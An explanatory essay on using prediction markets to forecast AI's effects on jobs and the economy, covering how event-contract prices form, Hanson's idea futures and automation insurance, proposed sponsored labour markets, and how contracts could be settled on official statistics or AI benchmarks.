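# Prediction markets on machine intelligence as a way to forecast AI-driven economic change

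## What is a prediction market, and why use one to forecast AI's economic effects?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoffs depend on a future event, and the organisers run it at least partly so that the prices can serve as forecasts. Before the term existed, bettors in New York traded openly on presidential elections, from the 1880s to the 1940s. The University of Iowa opened a small academic market on the 1988 election. The two largest exchanges today are Kalshi, which holds a US federal licence, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a blockchain. They list contracts on elections, sport, inflation and interest rates, and a few on technology. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a recent article in the economics newsletter Empiricrafting, proposes such markets for artificial intelligence. People would trade on how far AI will advance and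 how employment and wages will change, and everyone else would read the prices as forecasts.

### The event contract

The basic instrument is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The US Commodity Exchange Act does not define "event contract", but CFTC (2026), a notice from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, uses the term for derivatives that typically have a binary payoff.

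The holder of the YES side of an event contract collects $1 if the event happens, and the holder of the NO side collects $1 if it doesn't, so one YES and one NO together are worth exactly $1. In the example from Kalshi's *How are prices calculated?*, if YES costs 60 cents, NO should cost 40. The two displayed prices add up to more than $1 because each is the price at which someone will sell at that moment. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives a range for the total from $1.01 to more than $1.50. The excess over $1 is the spread. A wide spread usually means low liquidity, which means nobody can trade much without moving the price far.

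Suppose YES costs 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. She expects to collect 0.60 × $1 = 60 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents per contract. She may well lose this bet, but a trader who makes many such bets and whose beliefs are sound comes out ahead. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than the price implies has the same reason to buy YES, and anyone who thinks it is less likely has a reason to buy NO. Trading stops when the two sides want equal numbers of contracts at the going price.

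Several contracts on the same quantity, each with a different threshold, give a probability distribution rather than a single probability. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) shows this with Kalshi's contracts on monthly inflation. If a contract that pays $1 when unemployment is above 5% trades at 40 cents, and one that pays $1 when it is above 6% trades at 15 cents, the difference implies a 25% chance that unemployment lands between the two. Other contracts pay in proportion to a number, so their price estimates its expected value. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes these types of contract.

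### How a price forms

Take three traders and a contract that pays $1 if unemployment passes some threshold. They differ in how likely they think this is and in how much money they have. Assume also that each has logarithmic utility, meaning that every doubling of wealth brings the same added satisfaction. Such a trader is cautious: she bets more as the price moves further from her belief, but never everything she owns unless she is certain. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived how many YES contracts she wants:

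contracts = budget × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

A negative answer means she wants NO contracts. At a price of 50 cents, Ana and Ben, in the table below, want 288 YES contracts between them, while Cleo wants 576 NO contracts. Demand for YES is too low, so its price falls. At 40 cents, the traders want equal numbers of YES and NO contracts.

| Trader | Belief | Budget | Position at 40 cents | Money staked |
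|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | $120 | 250 YES | $100 |
| Ben | 60% | $240 | 200 YES | $80 |
| Cleo | 10% | $360 | 450 NO | $270 |

The stakes total $450, exactly enough to pay $1 on each of 450 contracts. The 40% is the average of the three traders' beliefs, weighted by their budgets. The unweighted average would be 53%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz proved that the price equals the budget-weighted average belief for any number of traders with logarithmic utility. If rich and poor traders hold the same spread of opinions, the price also equals the unweighted average.

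A prediction market's price roughly weights people's views by how much money they bet, and a few frequent traders supply most of the money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) examines Kalshi's records for the 2024 US election. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets had no relation to the politics of their home areas. People who traded only once behaved more like supporters, putting 73% of their money on Kamala Harris.

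Researchers disagree about whether weighting forecasts by money helps. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested that it might, if good forecasters grow richer over time and so count for more. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) reports a less encouraging result from the physicists Bouchaud and Farmer. Bold bets that happen to succeed multiply a trader's wealth, so a few people can end up with most of the money, and the weighted average forecast can then differ greatly from the unweighted one. Both effects could occur in the same market. Telling luck from skill takes many settled bets (settlement is the decision on whether the event happened, and the payment that follows), and traders get few of them on rare, slow events.

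### Manski's objection

The result above depends on logarithmic utility. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, instead assumed that traders care only about their average gain and ignore risk. Such a trader puts her whole budget on YES if her belief is above the price and on NO if it is below, however small the gap.

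On that assumption, Ana and Ben stake all of their combined $360 on YES and Cleo stakes her $360 on NO, so the market now balances at 50 cents. The price has moved by ten cents because the traders' attitudes to risk have changed, even though their beliefs and budgets have not.

In Manski's model, an observer can infer from a price of *p* only that a share *p* of the money belongs to buyers, the people who think the event is more likely than the price implies. The average belief could be as low as *p*², if the buyers' beliefs are barely above the price and everyone else thinks the event impossible. It could be as high as 2*p* − *p*², if the buyers are certain and everyone else's beliefs are barely below the price. A price of 50 cents is consistent with any average belief between 25% and 75%. At 10 cents the range narrows to between 1% and 19%, but the top is still 19 times the bottom.

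Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that Manski had picked the worst case. They calculated prices for several other attitudes to risk and found that the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief when beliefs were moderately close together, and that the gap was very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents. Steven Gjerstad made a similar argument in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*. In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted the result for logarithmic utility but maintained his general point that price depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

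The reply seems right for an ordinary election but is weaker for AI. The gap grows as beliefs spread out and as prices approach $0 or $1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found widely spread beliefs in a survey that asked Americans for the chance that shares would rise by 10% or more in a year. The answers averaged 31% with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the price the model produced from them depended heavily on the assumed attitude to risk. Opinions on AI and employment may well be as widely spread, and contracts on many of the outcomes people most want to know about would trade at a few cents.

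We can't tell from theory alone how large the error is in practice, but we can compare prices with outcomes. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) did this for more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative but had a favourite–longshot bias, meaning contracts on unlikely events cost too much for how often they pay. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which covers 588 million Polymarket trades, purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, though the margin of error includes zero. The result was a loss of 6 cents when each contract counted equally, and a gain of 4 cents when each group of related contracts counted equally. The bias is probably real, but nobody has a fixed correction to apply to a 5-cent price. Technology contracts made up about 1% of the money in the Polymarket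 sample, so they have little influence on the overall figures.

### The case for markets

Economists usually trace the idea behind prediction markets to Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is never all in one place. It consists of separate pieces of information about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship sailing half empty. In his example, if a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise, though hardly any of them know why it rose.

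Hayek was writing about goods that people use. A tin buyer responds to the price because he needs tin, whereas a trader in event contracts needs the prospect of profit or amusement to take part. Manski fairly objected that Hayek's argument was too vague to show that a betting price is a probability. But Hayek's claim that knowledge is dispersed among many people still applies to prediction markets. In 2004, Wolfers and Zitzewitz made the argument more definite by describing three mechanisms: traders lose money by betting against their real opinion, they can earn money by finding things out, and the market provides a rule for combining what they find.

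Prediction markets also respond quickly to news. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) tracked the market-implied chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in July 2025. It rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors and fell again after a strong employment report. The New York Fed's survey of market expectations, which they used for comparison, provides new data only every six weeks. About 150 days ahead, forecasts from the two sources had errors of similar size.

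Twenty-two scholars, including Kenneth Arrow and Robert Shiller, found prediction markets promising enough to ask the US government to lift unnecessary restrictions on them (Arrow, Forsythe et al., 2008, *The Promise of Prediction Markets*). But a market can only combine information that somebody has. In 2003, traders bet on whether searchers would find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz noted that bad public information misled the traders along with everyone else.

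### Why AI is a hard case

A forecast of AI's economic effect has to predict both how capable AI will become and how the economy will respond. People who agree about AI's capabilities can still disagree widely about the economic response. In Empiricrafting's account of the dispute, one camp expects AI to overtake most workers soon and to displace white-collar staff first, while many economists expect slow adoption because firms have to reorganise and invest before a new technology changes much.

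Forecasts of AI's capabilities and of its economic effects can differ by decades, even when they come from the same group of people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates technical capability from deployment and from wider social change. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, which leaves most of the 69-year gap unexplained. The survey is old by the standards of the field, and its dates would probably be earlier now.

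Hayek's argument applies better to the second question, what firms will do with AI, than to the first, what AI will be able to do. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts may hold the best scientific knowledge, and much of what there is to know about AI's future capabilities is scientific or is held by a few laboratories. Knowledge of what firms will do with AI is local. An office manager at an insurer may know that she will not replace the next three clerks who leave before this shows up in any statistic.

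Empiricrafting's central argument is that few people now have strong incentives to forecast which occupations will shrink, when, and how pay will change. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's recent survey, which paid economists to take part, gave them almost no incentive to be accurate. Meanwhile, students are choosing degrees, and governments are designing retraining schemes that take years to produce benefits.

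The answers are also years away, which weakens traders' incentive to bet on what they believe. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, points out that a trader who buys a contract for 50 cents, believing it has a 60% chance of paying $1, expects to gain the same 10 cents whether it settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years, she could earn more, at less risk, from a bond yielding 4% a year.

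Forecasting AI's economic effects calls for more than one kind of contract, because it involves both AI progress and economic change. A capability contract might pay $1 if an AI system passes a stated test by the end of 2029. An outcome contract might pay $1 if the US labour force participation rate, the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work, is below 60% in 2031. It would pay even if the rate fell for reasons other than AI, such as an ageing population. A conditional contract would also pay based on the participation rate, but traders would get their money back if no AI system had passed the test.

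The prices of the capability and outcome contracts do not determine the price of the conditional contract. If the capability contract trades at 50 cents and the outcome contract at 20, and both prices are read as probabilities, the chance that participation falls given that AI passes the test could be anywhere from zero to 40%. It is 40% if participation falls only in worlds where AI passes, and zero if it falls only in worlds where AI fails. Empiricrafting suggests that a gap between high capability prices and low labour-market prices would itself be informative, which is true when the prices are extreme. With capability at 90 cents and the fall in participation at 5, the chance of a fall given success cannot exceed about 6%. When prices are nearer the middle, only the conditional contract addresses the link between AI and jobs.

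## What markets have been proposed?

Proposals to bet on the arrival of machine intelligence go back at least to 1990, when Robin Hanson began publishing a scheme he called "idea futures", in which people would trade on disputed questions across science and technology. Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, was then an artificial intelligence researcher.

### Idea futures

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that academics win publications, grants and tenure by telling a story that other insiders like, whether or not it later proves correct. He thought this did the most harm when a scientific question mattered for policy, as with missile defence or the greenhouse effect, because the press turned to whichever scientists exaggerated most.

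Hanson proposed a market on most disputed scientific questions. Newspapers would print the odds, and journalists and officials would treat them as the current expert consensus. Anyone who made a confident claim in public would be challenged to back it with at least a token bet. His *Idea Futures*, a 1992 article in the futurist magazine *Extropy*, listed questions that readers might want answered, including when AIs would be "bucking for my job". One of his sample contracts paid $1 if a person landed on Mars by 2020.

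Hanson used continental drift to show how betting could discipline a debate. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915, his contemporaries called it impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. Hanson imagined Wegener opening a market and offering a small bet at odds that implied he had at least a 20% chance of being proved right. His opponents would have had to let the 20% stand or stake enough money to lower it, since ridicule alone would not have moved the price. Wegener would also have lost money by exaggerating his chances.

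People who make forecasts about distant technology have usually moved on before anyone can check them. Traders in Hanson's markets could profit before the answer is known. If such a market had existed for continental drift, Wegener or his children could have sold their contracts at a higher price as evidence for the theory accumulated.

Hanson also saw the market as a way to pay for research. In an invented example, a foundation spends millions subsidising a market on whether the neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value. The price settles at about 4 cents. A laboratory spends $300,000 on an experiment, finds that the chance of a high mass is at most 0.1%, and quietly bets against it. The laboratory then publishes its result, waits for the price to fall below 1 cent, and closes its position with a profit of $400,000. The foundation has to choose only the question, not the scientists or the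 method. *Idea Futures Publications*, Hanson's annotated list of his papers, uses the term "information prizes" for this approach.

The neutrino example applies only partly to AI and jobs. The laboratory could measure the mass at once and prove its result to other traders, but nobody can run an experiment today that reveals how many Americans will be working in 2036. A sponsor of a labour market contract would be paying for better guesses, and traders might need years to learn whose were better.

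In *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, Hanson credits the economist Edward Leamer with an earlier "half-baked scheme" under which scientific papers would list the prices at which their authors would buy and sell bets on decidable events. People had used bets as a debating tactic long before that. Around 1651, chemical physicians challenged the medical schools to divide several hundred sick people by lot, treat half each, and bet 300 florins on which side would have fewer funerals.

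### Private bets on automation

Small trials followed. The Foresight Institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) describes one at a 1999 meeting. But Hanson had to make his own bets on automation privately. His *How To Survive a Robot Uprising* (2015) reviews a book by the software engineer Martin Ford, who expected robots to leave most adults without work. Hanson doubted that this would happen soon, and had bet $1,200 against $100 that the share of US income going to labour would not fall below 40% by 2025. His *AI Boom Bet Offers* sets out the terms and reports that the share had recently fallen from 64% to 58% in a decade. At those odds, the bet made sense for him only if he put the chance of such a fall below 1 in 13, or about 8%.

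Hanson also offered 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware would not exceed 5% of the US economy by 2025. He reasoned that a boom in AI software would sharply increase demand for the machines that run it. Nobody accepted at first, but by 2015 he had staked $1,000 on the bet. He thought prediction markets on such questions would cost little to create.

People are now making much larger bets of this kind. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms that five people agreed on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 that it won't. Ignoring changes in the money's value, the first side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and the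 second side gains if it is below. The bet therefore shows that the two sides disagree about whether the chance exceeds 20%, but not by how much. The odds are also fixed at 4 to 1, whereas a market price would move with the news.

### Why insure workers with shares?

Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows why someone worried about losing a job to a machine might want to own capital, but he didn't propose a market in the paper.

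In the simplest version of the model, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital. Machines that can replace people count as extra labour. While these machines are too expensive to be worth building, wages rise with output per head, as they have in the past. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors keep building them until the return on them falls to that on ordinary computers. Because humans and machines doing the same work earn the same wage, human wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

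Hanson chose parameters under which computer prices halve every two years and the economy initially grows by 4.3% a year. After the switch to machine labour, growth rises to 45% a year. Over six years at those rates, wages fall to an eighth of their starting level while output grows about fifteenfold. This ruins people who live on their wages and makes those who own a constant share of the capital far richer.

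The result depends on machines being able to do essentially every job. If customers still insist on humans for some services, and these keep a constant share of output, wages rise with the economy again. Hanson found that with a 5% share, output would still double every 27 months. Even then, owning some capital would protect a worker if demand for human services turned out smaller than she hoped.

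### Robots-took-most-jobs insurance

Hanson later turned this reasoning into a plan he calls robots-took-most-jobs insurance. It uses split assets, a device from his idea futures papers. He described a bank that takes in one General Motors share and issues two claims, one that delivers the share if an event happens and one that delivers it if the event does not. The bank bears no risk because exactly one claim will pay. The share also keeps earning whatever General Motors earns, whereas cash backing an ordinary bet might earn nothing.

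The insurance plan starts with a definition of the event. Hanson's example is a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before some deadline. The asset, such as a fund that holds shares, bonds and property around the world, should be likely to keep substantial value whether or not this happens.

Suppose one share of the fund costs $100 and the deadline is the end of 2040. The bank splits the share into an "if" claim and an "if not" claim. Together they are worth one fund share, so when the "if" claim sells for $10, the "if not" claim must sell for $90. A worker buys the "if" claim, and an investor who thinks the danger is remote buys the "if not" claim.

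If the event happens by the deadline, the worker receives a fund share, which she can sell to pay her living expenses, and the investor receives nothing. If it doesn't, the worker loses $10 and the investor gets a fund share for $90. The investor's reward for providing the insurance is getting 11% more shares per dollar than someone who bought the fund directly.

The worker can sell her claim before the deadline. If mass automation begins to look likely, the price of the claim will rise, and people who lose their jobs early can sell then. As the deadline approaches, workers who still have jobs switch to claims with later deadlines. They can also build up their cover by buying a few claims a year.

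The forecast comes from dividing the price of the "if" claim by the price of a whole fund share. With several deadlines on sale at once, the ratios suggest when the event might happen as well as how likely it is. Here is an example with invented prices:

| Deadline (end of year) | "If" claim | "If not" claim | Ratio | Increase since previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $1 | $99 | 1% | |
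| 2035 | $4 | $96 | 4% | 3 points |
| 2040 | $10 | $90 | 10% | 6 points |

Read as probabilities, these ratios give the event a 3% chance for 2031–35 and a 6% chance for 2036–40. This reading assumes that a fund share is worth about the same whether or not the event happens. Hanson had noted in 1990 that the choice of asset should not affect the odds unless its performance is correlated with the event, and for mass automation it very probably is. If traders expect a fund share to be worth $300 after the event, they would pay $10 for the 2040 claim even at a chance of only about 3%. If they expect it to be worth $50, the same price implies a 20% chance. Hanson's growth model, in which owners of capital gain enormously, suggests that the ratio would overstate the chance of the event.

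Insurance based on the example event would also leave large gaps. US participation is now a little above 60%. A fall to 15% within five years would be a catastrophe for workers, but the insurance would pay them nothing unless participation then went below 10%. Hanson offered that threshold only as an illustration, and a higher one would help. But the insurance would then cost more, because a milder event is more likely.

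Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. That seems too low, because at fair odds $300 buys a payout of $30,000, or one year's wages, and the job losses he has in mind are permanent. Insuring twenty years' wages would cost about $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's pay, before accounting for interest. A smaller payout could be enough if automation made goods very cheap or greatly raised the return on capital.

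Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that if mass unemployment transforms society for the worse, insured people suffer too. Hanson replied that the more people have insurance, the less badly society will fare. This is a reasonable argument for insuring a whole population, but it gives an individual little reason to buy, because one person's claim does almost nothing to prevent disorder. The argument better supports Hanson's suggestion that technology companies could buy claims for their employees, and cities or regions for their citizens.

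Mowshowitz's objection also applies to the payout. Hanson acknowledged in 1990 that few people would bet on a nuclear war destroying civilisation, even if they wanted the insurance, because financial institutions might not survive to pay them. Robots-took-most-jobs insurance can help only if courts and banks still honour claims after most people have lost their livelihoods. Hanson also believes his plan faces a more immediate obstacle, because current regulations prevent the sale of split assets to workers.

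### Markets that a sponsor pays for

In 2026, Empiricrafting proposed contracts on the number of people in particular US occupations, their wages, employment rates and overall labour force participation. The contracts would settle one, two and five years ahead, using official statistics. A student choosing a degree could then look up the expected demand for accountants, much as a farmer looks up the futures price of corn.

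Other contracts would cover AI's capabilities. The newsletter considers existing questions, such as which company will have the best model by the end of June, too coarse to be very informative about the economy. It suggests contracts on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive games, or on practical thresholds. One such threshold is Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a house it has never been in.

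AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors would pay to get trading started. The newsletter acknowledges that the amount needed is unknown and that the plan needs a large sponsor. It also dismissed existing contests on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people submit probabilities without trading, as having few participants and weak incentives. A Metaculus employee replied that its tournament on labour automation has a $35,000 prize pool, $30,000 of it for accuracy, and also pays a team of professional forecasters. These incentives are not negligible, but they are small for a forecast of the entire US labour market.

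Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University, and Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, have asked for $250,000 for a four-month pilot to find out whether such markets are feasible. The money would pay for talks with exchanges and professional market makers, legal research, and a working group to design contracts and write a white paper. They also want to estimate the subsidies needed to make the markets informative, though the pilot would not subsidise any trading. If the results were promising, they would seek funding for a full programme, which they expect to cost about $10 million.

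With that budget, they would have to choose their questions carefully. US statistics cover about 830 occupations. An employment contract and a wage contract for each occupation at all three of Empiricrafting's horizons would make nearly 5,000 contracts. Even if the whole $10 million went on subsidies, each contract would receive about $2,000, and forecasting a range of outcomes would require several thresholds per contract. Covering a few dozen large occupations seems more realistic, but it would leave many students and retraining schemes without a price for the occupation relevant to them.

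Fradkin and Karger list four ways the project could fail. They might not raise enough for the subsidies, regulation might make the markets illegal, too few people might trade despite the incentives, or traders might be unable to build models that forecast the economy much better than existing methods do. More money might increase participation, but it would not necessarily improve the forecasts, because the relevant knowledge may not exist yet. The four-month pilot would probably provide more evidence about costs and legal obstacles than about forecasting ability, since it is too short to settle even a one-year contract. The project's funding request showed no money raised and no pledges.

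### Insurance or information?

A worker who buys an "if" claim wants protection, so she may accept odds somewhat worse than fair, as people do when they insure a house. This gives sceptical investors a reason to take the other side without a sponsor. The worker keeps her cover even if the price proves a poor forecast. But the premium she pays raises the price above the probability. Workers will also want insurance mainly against disasters, while a student deciding whether to train as a bookkeeper needs to know about a moderate decline in one occupation. A sponsor can pay for a market on that question, though the money is wasted if traders have no useful information.

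One market could provide both insurance and information. In his 1990 paper, Hanson imagined a cold fusion company betting against cold fusion, so that it would risk money only on its ability to develop the technology if it worked. A foundation that wanted to know whether cold fusion worked could have subsidised the same market. So far, there is little sign of demand for insurance against AI. Empiricrafting reports that firms have not shown enough interest in hedging AI's effects on the labour market, and Hanson says he has never persuaded any of the people he knows who worry about AI to pursue his plan. Unless that changes, sponsors will have to pay most of the cost of attracting informed traders.

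## How would a contract on AI and the economy be written and settled?

Traders in a market on AI and jobs need to know in advance exactly what would make each contract pay out. Empiricrafting sets four tests for a workable contract: verifiability, stability, robustness to gaming, and attention.

### The four tests

A contract is verifiable if anyone can check the outcome. For example, a contract on whether employment in a named occupation will be below a certain number in 2030 is verifiable because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the figure. Empiricrafting's example of an unverifiable contract is one on whether AI will have caused sales of the breakfast cereal Cheerios to double. Anyone can look up the sales, but there is no record of what they would have been without AI.

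The same problem rules out a contract on whether AI will have destroyed a million jobs. Economists can estimate such effects, for example by comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI. But the estimate depends on the comparison they choose, so traders would partly be betting on the choice of method.

A contract on total employment in an occupation can be settled without deciding what caused a change, but its price doesn't show what cause traders expect. If traders see a 30% chance that the number of insurance claims adjusters will fall by a quarter, they may be expecting AI, a recession or fewer car accidents. Total employment can also stay the same while AI takes over half the work on each claim, if other changes double the number of claims. A student choosing a career may not mind either problem, because she mainly wants to know whether the job will exist. A government deciding how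 long to pay unemployment benefits does need to know the cause, since jobs lost in a recession are more likely to come back than jobs lost to AI.

To be stable, a measure must be published with the same definition for the life of the contract. The US unemployment rate meets this requirement, but the number of people using one company's chatbot does not, because the company can redefine the number or stop disclosing it.

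How hard a contract is to game depends on how much it would cost a trader to change the outcome. Somebody with a few million dollars could distort the headcount of a small firm, but not national employment in a large occupation. A government, however, might be able to interfere with the national figures. President Trump fired the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, after a disappointing jobs report (Fortune, 2025). A contract that runs to 2031 relies on BLS staying independent until then, although the firing doesn't show that anyone has altered a figure.

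Attention means that enough people care to trade. Contracts on which company will have the best AI model pass this test, since people already trade them on Polymarket, while contracts on Cheerios sales fail. Empiricrafting concedes that unemployment contracts have also failed so far, for reasons it considers fixable.

Public attention can also lead an exchange to list a badly defined contract. In *What Prediction Markets Can See*, Adegbenro (2026) examined 6,047 Polymarket and Kalshi contracts on Africa and Latin America and scored a sample from 0 to 4 for how easily an exchange could word and settle them. Election contracts averaged 3.98, while those on security and conflict averaged 0.67. Yet contracts on US military action in Venezuela and the survival of the Venezuelan government attracted more money than any other group outside sport. If AI contracts follow the same pattern, exchanges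 will list dramatic questions about superhuman machines long before routine ones about claims adjusters, unless a sponsor pays for the routine ones.

### Official statistics

Five official US series could settle contracts on AI's economic effects:

| Series | Publication | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Employment and wages by occupation | Yearly, normally in March or April, for the previous May | None as a matter of routine |
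| Unemployment rate | Monthly | Yearly updates to the seasonal adjustment |
| Labour force participation rate | Monthly | Yearly updates to the seasonal adjustment |
| Productivity (output per hour) | Quarterly | A second estimate, then further changes when GDP or hours change |
| GDP | Quarterly | Two more estimates within about two months, then yearly and occasional larger updates |

The occupational figures come from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). BLS combines six half-yearly rounds, collected over three years, to get a sample of 1.1 million workplaces. About two-thirds of the workplaces respond, according to the bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The survey leaves out the self-employed.

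The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does not encourage people to use these figures to track changes over time, although Empiricrafting describes them as highly stable. The BLS *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the agency scales older survey rounds to match current employment in each industry, but assumes that the mix of occupations within an industry changes slowly. If AI changes the mix quickly, the published figure becomes roughly a three-year average, so a sudden fall appears only gradually.

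Job categories also change. Under the schedule in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the government will settle a new list of occupations in 2027 and agencies will adopt it from 2028, midway through a contract written today for 2031. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey takes three years to switch because it pools three years of data. During the switch that began in 2010, BLS temporarily merged human resources specialists into a larger group. That revision also widened the definition of market research analysts to include people who create marketing campaigns, so figures for that occupation before and after the change are not comparable. The BLS *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* history also records that the agency replaced 21 detailed occupations with broader groups in 2017 and adopted a new estimation method in 2021.

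Unemployment and participation rates come from a monthly survey of households, which BLS could not conduct for October 2025 because of the government shutdown. *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that there would be no unemployment rate for that month, and BLS never published one, though it later collected October payroll data from firms. A contract on a yearly average would be safer than one on a single month.

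The labor force participation rate is a more fragile basis for a contract than the unemployment rate. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopted new population estimates with fewer men aged 25 to 54 and more women over 65. *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (BLS, 2026) shows that the new estimates lowered the participation rate for December 2025 by 0.4 points, from 62.1% to 61.7%, without anyone leaving work. BLS did not revise the official figures for earlier months. For a contract that pays if participation drops below 60%, the change covered almost a fifth of the distance from 62.1% to 60%. BLS plans to update an experimental series that spreads such adjustments over time, and a contract could use that series as a fallback.

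The unemployment rate did not change. But people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so a contract on unemployment could miss many of the workers AI displaces.

Revisions can reverse the result of a contract. In early 2026, BLS cut its estimate of the jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. A contract on whether the economy had added at least 300,000 jobs would have paid YES on the old figure and NO on the new one. Accrue's *November Unemployment Rate* contract avoids this problem by settling on the first release, regardless of later revisions. Traders get their money sooner, but they have to forecast errors in the initial estimate as well as the economy.

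GDP and productivity figures go through the longest series of revisions, and their definitions change too. In 2013, for example, the US began counting research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP. Such changes also affect productivity figures because output is the numerator. Productivity figures can also arrive late. Econbrowser's *Betting on Shutdown at n=42.8 days* (2025) listed the productivity report among those likely to miss their dates. Revisions could easily decide a contract on whether productivity will grow by 2% or 2.5% in a given year, but they matter much less for one on whether GDP per head will grow by 15%.

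### Measures of what AI can do

A capability contract could be settled by the score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for testing AI systems, but developers may stop reporting that score before the contract ends. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, with automatic tests to check each solution. Developers soon adopted it as a standard measure. Eighteen months after the release, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. A five-year contract opened in August 2024 on whether any model would reach 90% would still have had three and a half years to run.

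OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some problems, which it must have seen in training. A model would probably have to remember some answers to reach 90%.

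Switching the contract to a fallback benchmark would not have worked. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken. The best score had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so a five-year contract on reaching 80% would have settled within its first year.

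The 90% contract could still settle, because anyone can run the old test, but we could no longer learn much about programming ability from its price. Its rules would also have to specify who runs the test and how. The research group Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 problems, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after the group upgraded the software that models use to work on the problems. Secret problems would be harder to memorise, but traders would have to trust whoever keeps them.

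Contracts could instead depend on a company declaring that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Such contracts fail two of Empiricrafting's tests, because the company can change its definition of AGI and insiders who have bet can influence whether and when it makes the announcement.

A panel of experts could judge questions that no statistic covers, such as whether AI can do most of a bookkeeper's work. But experts disagree even on narrow technical matters. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, software engineers found 34.1% of the problems broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 27.4%. A contract with a 30% threshold would have paid different traders depending on which group settled it. Some panel members would also leave over five years, and traders would have to guess who might replace them.

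Physical tests such as Wozniak's coffee test are harder to memorise, because each unfamiliar house presents the robot with a new problem. But somebody has to organise the test and decide how many houses and attempts to allow. If nobody does, a contract on whether a robot will pass by 2029 settles as NO even if several robots could have passed. A sponsor who wants this forecast should therefore pay for the test as well as the market.

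### A specimen contract

In their funding request on Manifund, a website where donors back projects, Fradkin and Karger promise to give each candidate contract fallback sources, rules for revisions and cancellation, and worked examples of settlement. A contract on claims adjusters, who investigate insurance claims and help decide what the insurer should pay, might look like this:

| Term | Rule |
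|---|---|
| Payoff | YES pays $1 if the US had fewer than 250,000 employed claims adjusters, examiners and investigators (occupation code 13-1031) in May 2031. Otherwise NO pays $1. |
| Source | The national OEWS estimate for May 2031, expected in spring 2032. |
| New job categories | If BLS has split the occupation, add the parts together. If BLS has merged it with auto damage appraisers, use the combined figure and a threshold of 259,000. |
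| Fallback source | If BLS has not published an OEWS estimate by the end of 2032, use the household survey. YES pays if average employment in the matching category was at least 23% lower in 2031 than in 2025. |
| Revisions | The first published figure counts, unless BLS corrects an error within 30 days. |
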